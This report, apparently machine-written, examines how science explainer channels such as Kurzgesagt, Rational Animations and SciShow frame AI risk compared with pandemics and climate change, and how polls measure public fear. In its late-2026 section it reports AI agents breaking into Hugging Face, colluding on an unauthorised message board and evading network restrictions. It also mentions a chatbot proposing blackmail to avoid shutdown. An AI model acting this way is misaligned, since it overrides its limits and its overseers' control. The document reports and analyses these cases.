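# AI risk in popular science media: how explainers present it beside pandemics and climate change, and what audiences take from it

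## Explainer media, catastrophic risks and what framing means

*Explainer media* are videos and similar popular formats that explain a scientific or technical subject to a general audience. The best-known examples are YouTube channels with millions of subscribers. These channels often cover pandemics and climate change, and several now also cover artificial intelligence (AI), both as a technology and as a possible danger to humanity. A second group of channels has emerged that covers little else.

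Researchers, campaigners and video makers disagree about how explainer videos should present AI, and about whether comparing it to pandemics or climate change helps audiences understand it. Following the disagreement requires knowing who makes the videos, what counts as a catastrophe, and what it means to frame a subject.

### General science channels and AI risk channels

A *general science channel* covers many sciences and sometimes AI. One of the largest is Kurzgesagt, the channel of a Munich animation studio that Philipp Dettmer founded in 2013. Its most watched video explains COVID-19 and has more than 89 million views. Veritasium is the channel of the physicist and presenter Derek Muller. Hank Green created SciShow in 2012, and MinuteEarth makes short illustrated films about the natural world.

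An *AI risk channel* deals mostly with the dangers of AI. *Subscriber count graphs of popular youtubers on ASI risk* (2026) lists nine such channels as of March 2026. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Rational Animations, a team of about 40, makes animated stories. Drew Spartz makes the channel Species. AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. Its makers describe their work as documentary storytelling about advanced AI and its risks.

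| Channel | Kind | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzgesagt | General science | More than 25 million (June 2026) |
| Veritasium | General science | More than 21 million (2026) |
| SciShow | General science | More than 8 million (July 2025) |
| MinuteEarth | General science | About 3.2 million (2026) |
| Rational Animations | AI risk | About 470,000 (2026) |
| Species | AI risk | More than 300,000 (April 2026) |
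| AI in Context | AI risk | About 250,000 gained from its first two videos (December 2025) |

The subscriber figure for Rational Animations comes from a commercial tracker, OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*. Another tracker, vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats*, listed 351,000 subscribers in April 2025, so the channel has grown by about a third since then. Kurzgesagt still has more than fifty times as many subscribers.

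Subscriber counts understate how many views a single AI risk video can get. According to 80,000 Hours, the first video from AI in Context has passed 10 million views and the second has passed 3 million, more than many general science videos ever get. Views are a loose measure of how much people watch, though, because most leave before the end. Abramovitch (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, compared the cost of AI risk channels with their reach. After talking to creators, he assumed that the average viewer watches a third of a video. One creator replied that the average for his own most viewed podcasts is 12 percent.

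Video makers can also be influential without a large audience. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety video makers they watched or liked best, and everyone named Robert Miles first, although Miles's view counts are modest. Three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This was an informal poll, apparently of people who already followed the subject, so it is evidence about recruitment to the field and provides very little information about the general public.

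The two kinds of channel differ more deeply in purpose. The makers of Rational Animations write in their channel description, which vidIQ reproduces, that they want AI systems to share human values and not to cause our extinction. General science channels have no such commitment. Hank Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that he wants to expose viewers to a variety of views on AI, and that he leans towards thinking it silly to expect AI to kill us.

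Science explainers and AI risk advocacy sometimes overlap. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, sponsored a SciShow episode that drew 1.8 million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. Viewers may therefore hear an AI risk group's concerns on a general science channel, from a presenter who does not fully share them.

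### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of severe harm to people across the world. Nuclear war is the standard example. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The second category is much narrower. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

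All three of the dangers that explainer media set side by side could qualify as global catastrophic risks, by different routes:

- A pandemic would qualify if a pathogen, natural or engineered, spread fast and killed a large share of those it infected, and it would be existential only if too few people survived to recover.
- Climate change would qualify through heat, flooding and failed harvests on several continents at once, while a route from there to extinction is longer and usually runs through other disasters, such as famine or war.
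- AI would qualify if people used it to cause mass harm, or if systems more capable than their makers escaped human control, and a permanent loss of control would be existential even if nobody died on the day it happened.

The evidence for AI risk differs in kind from the evidence for pandemics and climate change. Almost every adult viewer has lived through a pandemic, and scientists have measured the warming of the climate for decades. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so an explainer has to argue from how present systems behave to how future ones will, and many experts reject that inference. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The newspaper cited no survey for "most", and an expert can doubt that the danger is imminent and still take it seriously.

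### Frames and framing effects

A *frame* is the choice of what a message presents as the problem, its cause, its remedy and the viewer's part in it. Two messages about the same event can differ in all four.

For one of his videos, Spartz used a test by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. An invented script might present the test as follows.

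> In a test by the company Anthropic, a chatbot suggested blackmail as a way to avoid a shutdown. We may soon be unable to control the most capable machines, because rival companies are racing to build them. Governments should agree to stop the race. You can call your representative and ask for a treaty.

Another script could open with the same sentence and go somewhere else.

> In a test by the company Anthropic, a chatbot suggested blackmail as a way to avoid a shutdown. Offices are filling up with unreliable software, because companies sell it before they finish testing it. Regulators should require independent tests before a sale. Ask your employer which tests its chatbot has passed.

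The first script presents the problem as a loss of control over machines, caused by a race between companies. The remedy is a treaty, and the viewer is a citizen who can call a representative. In the second script, the problem is a faulty product sold in haste, which a testing rule would remedy, and the viewer is an employee with a question for the boss.

A *framing effect* is a difference in what people believe, feel or intend to do that comes from the frame, when the facts they receive are the same. Keeping the facts the same is hard. Even the two scripts above differ slightly, since only the first includes the claim that companies are racing, and only the second includes the claim that they sell untested software. Someone who had never heard of the race would learn about it from the first script, and might worry more because of that new information rather than the frame.

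Real messages mix wording and facts far more heavily. Spartz told an audience in Berkeley that his video about the Anthropic test flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The new title changed the wording, but it also gave people a different and more alarming fact. Some of the growth may also have come from elsewhere, since no comparable audience saw the old title over the same period.

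Many studies of AI messages cannot show what caused a change in people's views. In a *pre-post study*, researchers might ask people about their worries before and after a film about AI risk. If worry rises, the cause could be the film's facts, its frame, its music or simply half an hour spent thinking about the subject. A *randomised experiment*, which assigns people by chance to different messages or to none, can show the effect of the whole film by comparing people who saw it with people who did not. To isolate the effect of the frame, researchers have to give each group the same facts and change only the problem, the cause, the remedy or the viewer's role, ideally one at a time. Another group that reads only the bare facts would show how much of the change the information alone produces.

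If the information in an explainer is mostly what affects viewers, a calm presenter and an alarming one could produce much the same result, as long as both are accurate and people keep watching. If the framing is what affects them, a channel that chooses between framing AI risk as human extinction and framing it as the safety of office software is also choosing what its audience will want afterwards, even when every fact in the script is correct.

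### The 2023 statement on AI risk

The best-known comparison of AI with other catastrophes is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories say that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies. They give pandemics and nuclear war as examples but do not mention climate change.

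More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release, Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders of Meta had signed.

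The statement omits climate change, but people who work on climate signed it, including Bill McKibben, a prominent writer and campaigner on global warming, and Alan Robock, a professor of climate science at Rutgers University. The Center for AI Safety counted climate scientists among its coalition. It gave no reason for its choice of examples in either the statement or the press release. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that pandemics and nuclear war are easier to picture suddenly killing very large numbers of people, which suits a sentence about extinction, and that climate change divides political parties in the United States.

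The statement supplies little of the four-part frame. It names a problem and ranks it, but assigns no cause, proposes no particular remedy and gives the reader nothing to do. The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the statement short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let experts see how many others shared that concern. A longer text would have forced company heads and their critics to agree on who was at fault.

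In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, filled some of the gaps. He argued that pandemics had not been on the public's mind before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up safeguards and institutions for AI. He added that countries had managed to cooperate on nuclear risks and should put the same effort into AI. He used pandemics as an example of a danger that people ignored until it arrived, and nuclear weapons as an example of one that governments have learned to manage together.

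The headline of the same release made a stronger claim than the statement it announced. The signatories wanted AI extinction risk to be a priority alongside the other two, while the headline put the risk itself on the scale of nuclear war. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, for instance by thinking that extinction from AI is very unlikely but worth preventing because so much would be lost. Neither version gives a probability or a date, so an expert who sees no imminent danger could consistently sign the statement.

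### Recorded events and forecasts in late 2026

In October 2026, videos warning about AI often combine events that have happened with forecasts. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had traded messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had slipped past network restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government sites. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved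 the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. These events show agents breaking limits set by their makers, though none came near a global catastrophe. The claim that AI could kill everyone is still a forecast. Jacob Coxon made it when he resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could do so by the end of the decade, as quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, made a narrower forecast that observers will be able to check within about two years. He predicted much faster gains in AI capability in 2027 and 2028, as AI takes over more of the research that improves it.

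## How the videos portray AI, pandemics and climate change

Popular videos on AI, pandemics and climate change tend to differ in all four parts of the frame, from the problem they describe to the role they give the viewer. They also differ in whether they give a probability or a date, which sources they cite and what mood they end on.

A handful of well-known videos can illustrate ways that explainers treat AI, pandemics and climate change, but cannot show how common each treatment is. To find that out, researchers would have to select videos by a fixed rule and code every one for the same features.

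### Kurzgesagt on three subjects

Kurzgesagt has covered AI, pandemics and climate change in the same style, with bright flat animation, an unhurried narrator and a page of sources linked under the video. In March 2020 it released *The Coronavirus Explained & What You Should Do*. The first part follows the virus into the lungs, where it makes cells produce copies of it and provokes the immune system into damaging healthy tissue. The video then explains that if the virus spreads fast, more people fall seriously ill at once than doctors can treat, and some die who could have been saved, whereas a slower spread lets hospitals cope and gives researchers time to work on a vaccine. Viewers can help slow the spread the day they watch by washing with soap, keeping their distance and accepting quarantine.

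*We WILL Fix Climate Change!*, from April 2022, opens with the despair of young people who wonder whether they have a future. The narrator responds with evidence of progress. Solar, wind and battery prices have fallen steeply, and several rich countries have cut their emissions while their economies grew. A decade earlier, the world seemed to be heading for 4 degrees of warming or more by 2100, but by 2022 existing policies pointed to about 3. Kurzgesagt concedes that this much warming would still do enormous damage, but argues that the trend is encouraging and that giving up mostly helps those who profit from delay. It asks viewers to stay hopeful enough to keep pressing for change.

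Kurzgesagt's *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024) begins with a definition of intelligence, which covers learning, reasoning and solving problems with the knowledge and skills one has gained. The narrator then equates intelligence with power. The earliest brains, in flatworms 500 million years ago, were tiny clusters of nerve cells. Brains use a lot of energy, so most animals had only enough intelligence for a narrow range of tasks. But the intelligence of humans' ancestors became general, useful for almost any problem, and eventually gave one species control of the planet. The video doesn't recommend a habit to viewers or describe a reassuring trend.

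The video describes the history of AI as a similar progression. Programs from the 1960s correspond to the flatworm. The chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 is perhaps a bee, brilliant at one task but useless at others. Later, programmers stopped breaking every problem into small steps and let *neural networks*, software loosely modelled on nerve cells, learn from large amounts of data. The narrator says this is a massive simplification and that nobody knows exactly what happens inside these networks. The latest stage is ChatGPT, which Kurzgesagt calls far broader than anything before it but still narrow, because it does not understand what it writes.

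Kurzgesagt acknowledges that it is speculating from here on. An *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) could do any mental task, as people can, and its owners could copy it, since it would be software. The narrator imagines a million copies working around the clock at ten times human speed. Even if they worked only human hours, they would do the work of ten million people, more than the eight million scientists Kurzgesagt says there are today. They could cure cancer or fire the weapons in a war. If they also did AI research, each improvement could speed up the next, and over months or perhaps decades this might produce a superintelligence that would find humans as limited as we find squirrels.

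Kurzgesagt's narrator says powerful AI could bring unimaginable wealth or bring about our end, and that the only certainty is that some of the world's richest companies are racing to build it. He adds that most AI researchers expect AGI this century, perhaps within a few years, but gives no probability of catastrophe. The video also offers no way to reduce the risk. Its only suggestions for worried viewers are a sponsor's online course, presented as a way to prepare for the AI future, and a joke "Survival Kit" from Kurzgesagt's shop for anyone scared of a takeover, which includes socks, a towel and a notebook supposedly safe from digital super-beings.

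The argument relies mainly on the comparison with evolution, which is weaker than it looks. Companies design AI systems, test them and decide when to release them, whereas nobody designed the descendants of flatworms. Placing intelligence on a single ladder also hides how uneven AI's abilities are. A chess computer that no human can beat, but that can do nothing else, has no obvious place between a worm and a person. The comparison clearly shows why greater intelligence might matter, but it gives much less reason to think that AI will keep getting more intelligent, or that the most intelligent systems will behave as humans have.

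In 2025 Kurzgesagt published a video about an AI harm that viewers could already see. FlowingData, a site about charts and statistics, said the video covered the flood of fake clips made with AI and what happens to the internet once nobody can tell fake from real. Kurzgesagt has also published a suspenseful video about superintelligence. Someone who saw only that video would come away with a very different idea of what is wrong with AI than someone who saw only the 2025 one.

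### A rising line and a campaign

Rational Animations made its own version of the superintelligence story in 2025, in partnership with ControlAI. Arthur Frost, a writer for the channel, and Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, adapted the script from a longer text called The Compendium. They open by quoting the 2023 statement in full and promise to explain how the world could get from ChatGPT to AI that kills everyone.

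They draw a line of AI capability over time. In 2019 OpenAI's model GPT-2 could answer short factual questions. By 2022 its successors could tell stories and write simple software, and by 2025 the best models could pass PhD-level exams and write entire applications. Frost and Miotti then extend the line through three future points:

1. AI designs and builds new AI without human help, and the line becomes much steeper.
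2. AI becomes superintelligent, better at every intellectual task than all of humanity together.
3. AI approaches the limits that physics sets, at a point they label, "somewhat fancifully", as machine gods.

Humanity would probably die out at the third point, for the same reason that humans have driven other species extinct. The machines would not need to hate people to kill them, just as builders don't need to hate the ants they kill on a building site.

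The line in the script has no unit. Exams passed, stories written and software built are different things, so no one can add them up to predict a date. Frost and Miotti acknowledge that they do not know when any of this would happen. They call extinction the default path if companies keep building AI as they do now, a phrase that suggests a high probability without giving a number.

Frost and Miotti also respond to the doubts that AI really thinks and that its progress will continue. They say it hardly matters whether AI thinks, since a chess program beats the world champion whether or not it understands chess. A year earlier, Kurzgesagt had instead cited ChatGPT's lack of understanding as a reason to call it narrow. On progress, Frost and Miotti reply that people have wrongly predicted for years that it would stall. That record is a good reason to distrust the next such prediction, but it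 cannot show that progress will never stall.

Part of the film's case that AI progress won't hit a wall is mathematical. The narrator says that a large enough AI model should be able to do any intellectual task that humans can, while the universal approximation theorem appears on the screen. A reader commenting on *RA x ControlAI video*, a post about the film on the forum LessWrong, called this dishonest. The theorem concerns continuous functions, in which small changes in input cause only small changes in output. For any such function on a bounded range, and any margin of error above zero, some neural network stays within that margin everywhere on the range. The reader pointed out that polynomials have the same property, and that nobody expects polynomials to take over the world. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists. A forecast depends on how large the network must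 be and whether training on real data would find it, and the theorem doesn't settle either question. The narrator's claim could still be true, but the theorem gives it very little support.

The rest of the argument depends on speed and control. Once one AGI exists, its makers can run millions of copies, and an improvement that one copy discovers can spread to all the others. Safety training is still easy to get around, and researchers only partly understand how a model makes its choices. Frost and Miotti want companies to slow down or stop until governments have built institutions for the technology and scientists have learned to control it. They ask viewers to visit ControlAI's website and join its campaign. Their frame therefore includes a cause, a remedy and a task for the viewer, while Kurzgesagt's AI video includes only a cause.

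The script relies heavily on appeals to authority and overstates one of them. Frost and Miotti say that the founders of every top AI company have spoken out about the risk of extinction. No leader of Meta signed the 2023 statement, so it supports the claim only if Meta does not count as a top AI company.

### SciShow and the missing word

Hank Green presented SciShow's *We've Lost Control of AI* (2025), which ControlAI sponsored. He also relies on the 2023 statement, and two critics object to how he uses it. One, the blogger at fromjason.xyz, complains in *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) that Green reads the statement almost word for word but drops "extinction". According to the essay, the word is also missing from the video's description, although the ControlAI page linked there uses it three times. The blogger suspects it was left out either from embarrassment or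 to worry viewers just enough that they click.

A transcript fragment in the blogger's working notes, fromjason.xyz's *Zebras all the way down*, casts doubt on the charge that Green cut a word out of a quotation. In it, Green says in his own words that the signatories warn about "addressing the risk of AI", then says "quote" before the part about a global priority alongside pandemics. If the transcript is right, he paraphrased the first half of the signatories' sentence and quoted the second. Viewers still heard a milder claim than the signatories made. Someone who had never read the statement could take the risk to be anything from faulty software to human extinction.

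In the essay, the blogger also makes a mistake, writing that the Nobel Prize winners signed a different document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and treating it as the original. The Red Lines call appeared in September 2025, more than two years after the 2023 statement. Hinton and Hassabis both signed the statement and each won a Nobel Prize in 2024, so Green could fairly mention prize winners.

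However, the choice between the two documents changes how the risks are framed. The Red Lines call lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and does not mention extinction. Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, argues in *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI* that SciShow should have cited it. He counts eleven Nobel laureates who signed only the Red Lines call. Green could have cited a document that had more laureates' signatures and described harms much closer to his audience's lives.

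Brown's best-known objection is to Green's comparison of AI with atomic power. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, about six and a half years after physicists announced nuclear fission in January 1939. AI has had some eight decades to develop, since researchers described the first artificial neural networks in the 1940s. Brown concludes that AI is neither as new nor as exceptional as explainers make it sound.

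The dates are accurate, but the conclusion depends on the starting point. AI spread extremely fast if the count begins with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 rather than in the 1940s. People who compare AI with atomic weapons are also often thinking of something other than speed, such as the scale of the possible damage or the need for countries to cooperate, and the dates cannot show whether they are right about that.

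Another of Brown's complaints is more useful to viewers. Green describes an Anthropic test about dangerous weapons, and Brown points out that the company had switched off the model's safeguards for it. AI companies do this to learn what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. The result is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could get from the public version, so viewers need to know that the safeguards were off.

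Brown groups the faults he finds in SciShow, Kurzgesagt and the presenter Kyle Hill under three headings: lethality, inevitability and exceptionalism. The charge of inevitability fits some channels better than others. Kurzgesagt ends its AI video with humanity running towards whatever is coming, and shows nobody who could change course. But Frost and Miotti made their video to persuade people that AI companies can and should stop.

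SciShow's framing of AI also varies between its own videos. *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, made with the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, starts with films, which tend to have AI take over once it becomes conscious. The host, Stefan Chin, then turns to how AI without consciousness already influences people's lives. The video's description directs viewers to an article on why people could not simply switch off a dangerous AI.

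### Weapons, scenarios and a feature film

Some explainers take the danger of AI as given and concentrate on how it could harm us. In *Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All*, a video for MinuteEarth, David Goldenberg accepts that misaligned AI (AI whose goals or behaviour do not match what people intended) would be dangerous, and asks what exactly it could do if it decided to kill us. He does not address how likely an AI is to make that decision. The video's description includes a call to "prevent the AI apocalypse" through a ControlAI campaign page.

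Goldenberg's sources are much broader than SciShow's. According to fromjason.xyz, everything Green cites comes from Anthropic, ControlAI or the Center for AI Safety. The MinuteEarth video lists eight sources: four journal articles, three papers from an online archive where researchers can post work before peer review, and a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND. Vermeer considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate warming as routes to extinction. He found that it would be extremely hard for an AI to cause extinction, though he could not rule it out. His account is calmer than the video's title suggests.

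AI in Context based its first big success, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. The scenario is a month-by-month story about an invented company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In one of its two endings, the race continues and AI kills humanity. In the other, the developers slow down in time to keep control. Such a story has detail in place of the missing evidence. Viewers can judge whether each step seems believable, but a long chain of believable steps can still be unlikely, because every step has to come true.

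Videos can also easily leave out a scenario's conditions. The narrator of BBC World Service's *AI2027*, an eight-minute explainer on the same document, calls it controversial and influential, then tells viewers that it predicts humanity "will be wiped out" within five years. That sentence omits the document's alternative ending, in which people survive, so anyone who stops watching there hears extinction forecast as certain.

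When 80,000 Hours released another AI in Context video in early 2026, it explained that the channel had approached its central message indirectly and had never set out one complete argument for why people might lose control of AI. The new video adapts *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It keeps a story, about a fictional AI called Sable, and adds explanation around it. It also makes more room for disagreement than any of the other superintelligence videos. Aric Floyd, the presenter, interviewed Soares for five hours and spoke to people with other views of the book, including a member of the US Congress and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. The team also says in the video where it disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares.

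The video's extra ambition had drawbacks. One viewer who commented on the announcement thought it might be too technical for a general audience. Another could not follow the plot, and wondered why the virus stopped after affecting 10 percent of people and what the AI was trying to achieve. The makers also tried harder to give viewers clear next steps, with a web page for those who want more background, new skills or job openings. A third commenter asked for something to do besides working in AI safety, such as donating. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation, so it naturally treats its audience as possible recruits, but most viewers are unlikely to change jobs because of a film.

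Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell brought a similar mixture of alarm and argument to cinemas in 2026 with *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He interviews people who expect a catastrophe, people who expect enormous benefits, and the heads of AI companies. The viewer follows a worried parent instead of a chart. Roher ends somewhere between dread and hope, hence the "apocaloptimist" of the subtitle.

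### What changes with the subject

Kurzgesagt's three videos make for a fairly clean comparison because they cover different subjects in the same style. The Rational Animations video shows how a campaign covers what Kurzgesagt leaves out.

| Feature | Coronavirus (Kurzgesagt, 2020) | Climate change (Kurzgesagt, 2022) | AI (Kurzgesagt, 2024) | AI (Frost and Miotti, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A new virus could overwhelm hospitals | Warming, and despair about it | A machine could surpass human intelligence | Superintelligent AI could end humanity |
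| Cause | Infection from person to person | Emissions, and interests that profit from delay | Companies racing to build stronger AI | Companies and countries racing ahead of safety research |
| Remedy | Soap, distance, quarantine | Clean energy and stronger policies | None | Slow down or stop until control is possible |
| Viewer's part | Avoid infecting others | Stay hopeful and press for change | Learn more | Join ControlAI's campaign |
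| Probability or date | Fast or slow spread, depending on behaviour | About 3 degrees by 2100 under existing policies | AGI this century; no odds of catastrophe | No date or number; extinction as the "default path" |
| Sources | Linked list | Linked list | Linked list | The 2023 statement and other expert warnings |
| Mood at the end | Shared responsibility | Hope | Suspense | Urgency |

The videos differ most in whether the harm they describe has already happened. In March 2020 hospitals in northern Italy were already full, so Kurzgesagt could explain how infection works without arguing that the virus existed. The climate video starts with measured warming and then discusses where policy is taking it. Both can therefore spend most of their time on mechanisms and remedies. In the AI videos, the writers first have to argue that the danger is real, using analogies with flatworms, squirrels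 and ants, or trends and scenarios. This takes many minutes and leaves less time for what to do about it.

The videos also differ in who causes the danger. Anyone who catches a virus may pass it on, so the coronavirus video could address all viewers as part of both the problem and the solution. Almost everybody produces emissions too, though in very unequal amounts. In the superintelligence videos, a few companies create the danger, and viewers can hardly affect it through their own habits. Their role is usually to put pressure on somebody else, which makes a lobbying group an obvious partner for the videos' makers. Crash Course, an educational series from SciShow's producer, Complexly, takes another route. Its video *How Should AI Be Governed?* presents rules as the remedy, from the policies of AI laboratories to international treaties. Crash Course tells viewers in the description that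 "we do have a say" and asks them to learn how governance works before, or perhaps instead of, joining a campaign.

Kurzgesagt could make a hopeful climate video because decades of work by governments and engineers had produced results it could show, such as cheaper solar power and falling emissions. AI has no comparable record of a catastrophe that people saw coming and steadily reduced, so a hopeful AI video would have to rely on proposals. The difference in mood is therefore partly due to the subject. But Kurzgesagt also chose to show no remedy at all in its AI video, although researchers and governments had made plenty of proposals by August 2024.

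The explainers also bring climate change and pandemics into their discussions of AI. Kurzgesagt's AI video presents climate change as something that AGI might fix, along with ageing and cancer. *The Alien in the Room* (2025), from the radio show Radiolab, opens with one presenter guessing that the theme of the moment is climate change and another joking that nobody cares about that any more, before they move on to AI. Pandemics appear as a harm that AI could cause. Kurzgesagt imagines somebody using AGI to engineer a virus that kills only people with green eyes, and Sable spreads a virus in the AI in Context film. MinuteEarth's list of papers includes one about AI and biological threats. An engineered disease gives the writers a way to show software physically harming people, and almost every viewer has known since 2020 how a pandemic unfolds.

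## What the public knows and fears about AI, pandemics and climate change

Most people who watch an explainer about AI, pandemics or climate change already have some opinion about the danger. In American polls from 2026, large majorities are concerned that AI could threaten humanity, but very few people count it among the most important issues. How concerned people seem about AI compared with pandemics and climate change depends heavily on the format of the question.

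### Polls since the July incidents

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25 percent were not. The pollsters spoke to 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI was pausing the training of its most capable models.

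A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent might reasonably say they are somewhat concerned about it. Politico offered more finely graded answers in a mid-September poll of 12,407 adults in six countries. Among the Americans, 17 percent thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk, 26 percent a moderate one, 15 percent a very small one and 7 percent none. These figures are third-hand, taken from 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report that relays them through the news agency TASS.

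The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, has a summary line in which about two-thirds of respondents warn of "moderate risk". That total combines the 26 percent who chose the middle answer with those who chose something worse, but a reader could easily think they all chose the middle answer.

It is hard to tell whether the summer's events changed many minds, because that requires a poll question asked both before and after them. Quinnipiac asked one such question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In mid-March, 55 percent of 1,397 adults expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, as Birnbaum (2026) reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*. In late September the figure was 53 percent. Each poll has a margin of error of a little over 3 points,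 so only a change of about 5 points or more would stand out from chance. Opinion of AI's effect on daily life therefore grew more negative over the year before the incidents and then stayed roughly the same. But a break-in by AI agents at a software company could make people more afraid for humanity without changing what they expect from AI at work or at home, and this question would not measure that fear.

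Americans mostly want AI companies to go slower. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

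### AI and climate change in one list of fears

A poll about AI alone cannot show whether people fear it more than other dangers. Researchers were already asking Americans to consider AI among other global risks several years before ChatGPT, and Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has a section on this comparison. RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports that when Americans were asked which of five threats to humanity was most concerning, more chose nuclear war than climate change, a pandemic, AI or an asteroid.

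The newest ranking that includes both AI and climate change is the Chapman University Survey of American Fears, released in October 2026. It gives people a long list of possible fears and counts how many are "afraid" or "very afraid" of each. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), David Brancaccio reported that AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Climate change ranked lower, just above AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships.

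Chapman surveyed 1,221 adults between 7 and 21 April, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey. The results appeared in October, but respondents could not have been reacting to the July break-in because they answered before it happened.

The exact ranks mean little because the margin of error is 3.79 points. Fear of AI in politics stood at 51.9 percent, and fear that a loved one will fall seriously ill stood at 51.8 percent. The order from third to tenth place could be due to chance, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*.

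Popular Science also wrote, incorrectly, that Chapman had never asked about AI before. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) shows that 49.2 percent were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, though that fear did not make the top ten that year. A year later, fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7 percent. Other highly ranked fears had become less common. Even fear of corrupt government officials, which ranked first in both years, fell from 69.1 percent to 61.1 percent. AI's rise in the ranking is therefore due in good part to new questions and a general decline in fear, and is weak evidence that Americans have become more afraid of AI.

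Such a list also makes it hard to compare AI with climate change, because it divides AI into several harms. Someone who already worries about elections may well be afraid of "AI harming the political process" without thinking much about AI. Reported fear of disease depends heavily on which threat is named. In 2025, 52.3 percent were afraid of biological warfare, but only 19.3 percent were afraid of catching seasonal flu. Neither figure measures fear of a pandemic, which could plausibly fall anywhere between them.

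### How the format of a question changes the answer

Four polls from 2023 and 2024 show how a poll's format can affect its results. They are too old to be a good guide to opinion in late 2026, but pollsters still use all four formats.

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that often studies existential risk, asked Americans for the most likely cause of human extinction. The same month, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes. In a British YouGov poll, also in 2023, people could choose up to three causes from a list. For *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down three causes without a list to choose from.

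| Question | Country and date | AI | Climate change | Pandemic | Nuclear war or weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single most likely cause of extinction | US, April 2023 | 4% | – | – | 42% |
| Three causes in the person's own words | Britain, July–August 2024 | 9% | 58% | 37% | 42% |
| Up to three causes from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% | 38% | 29% | 55% |
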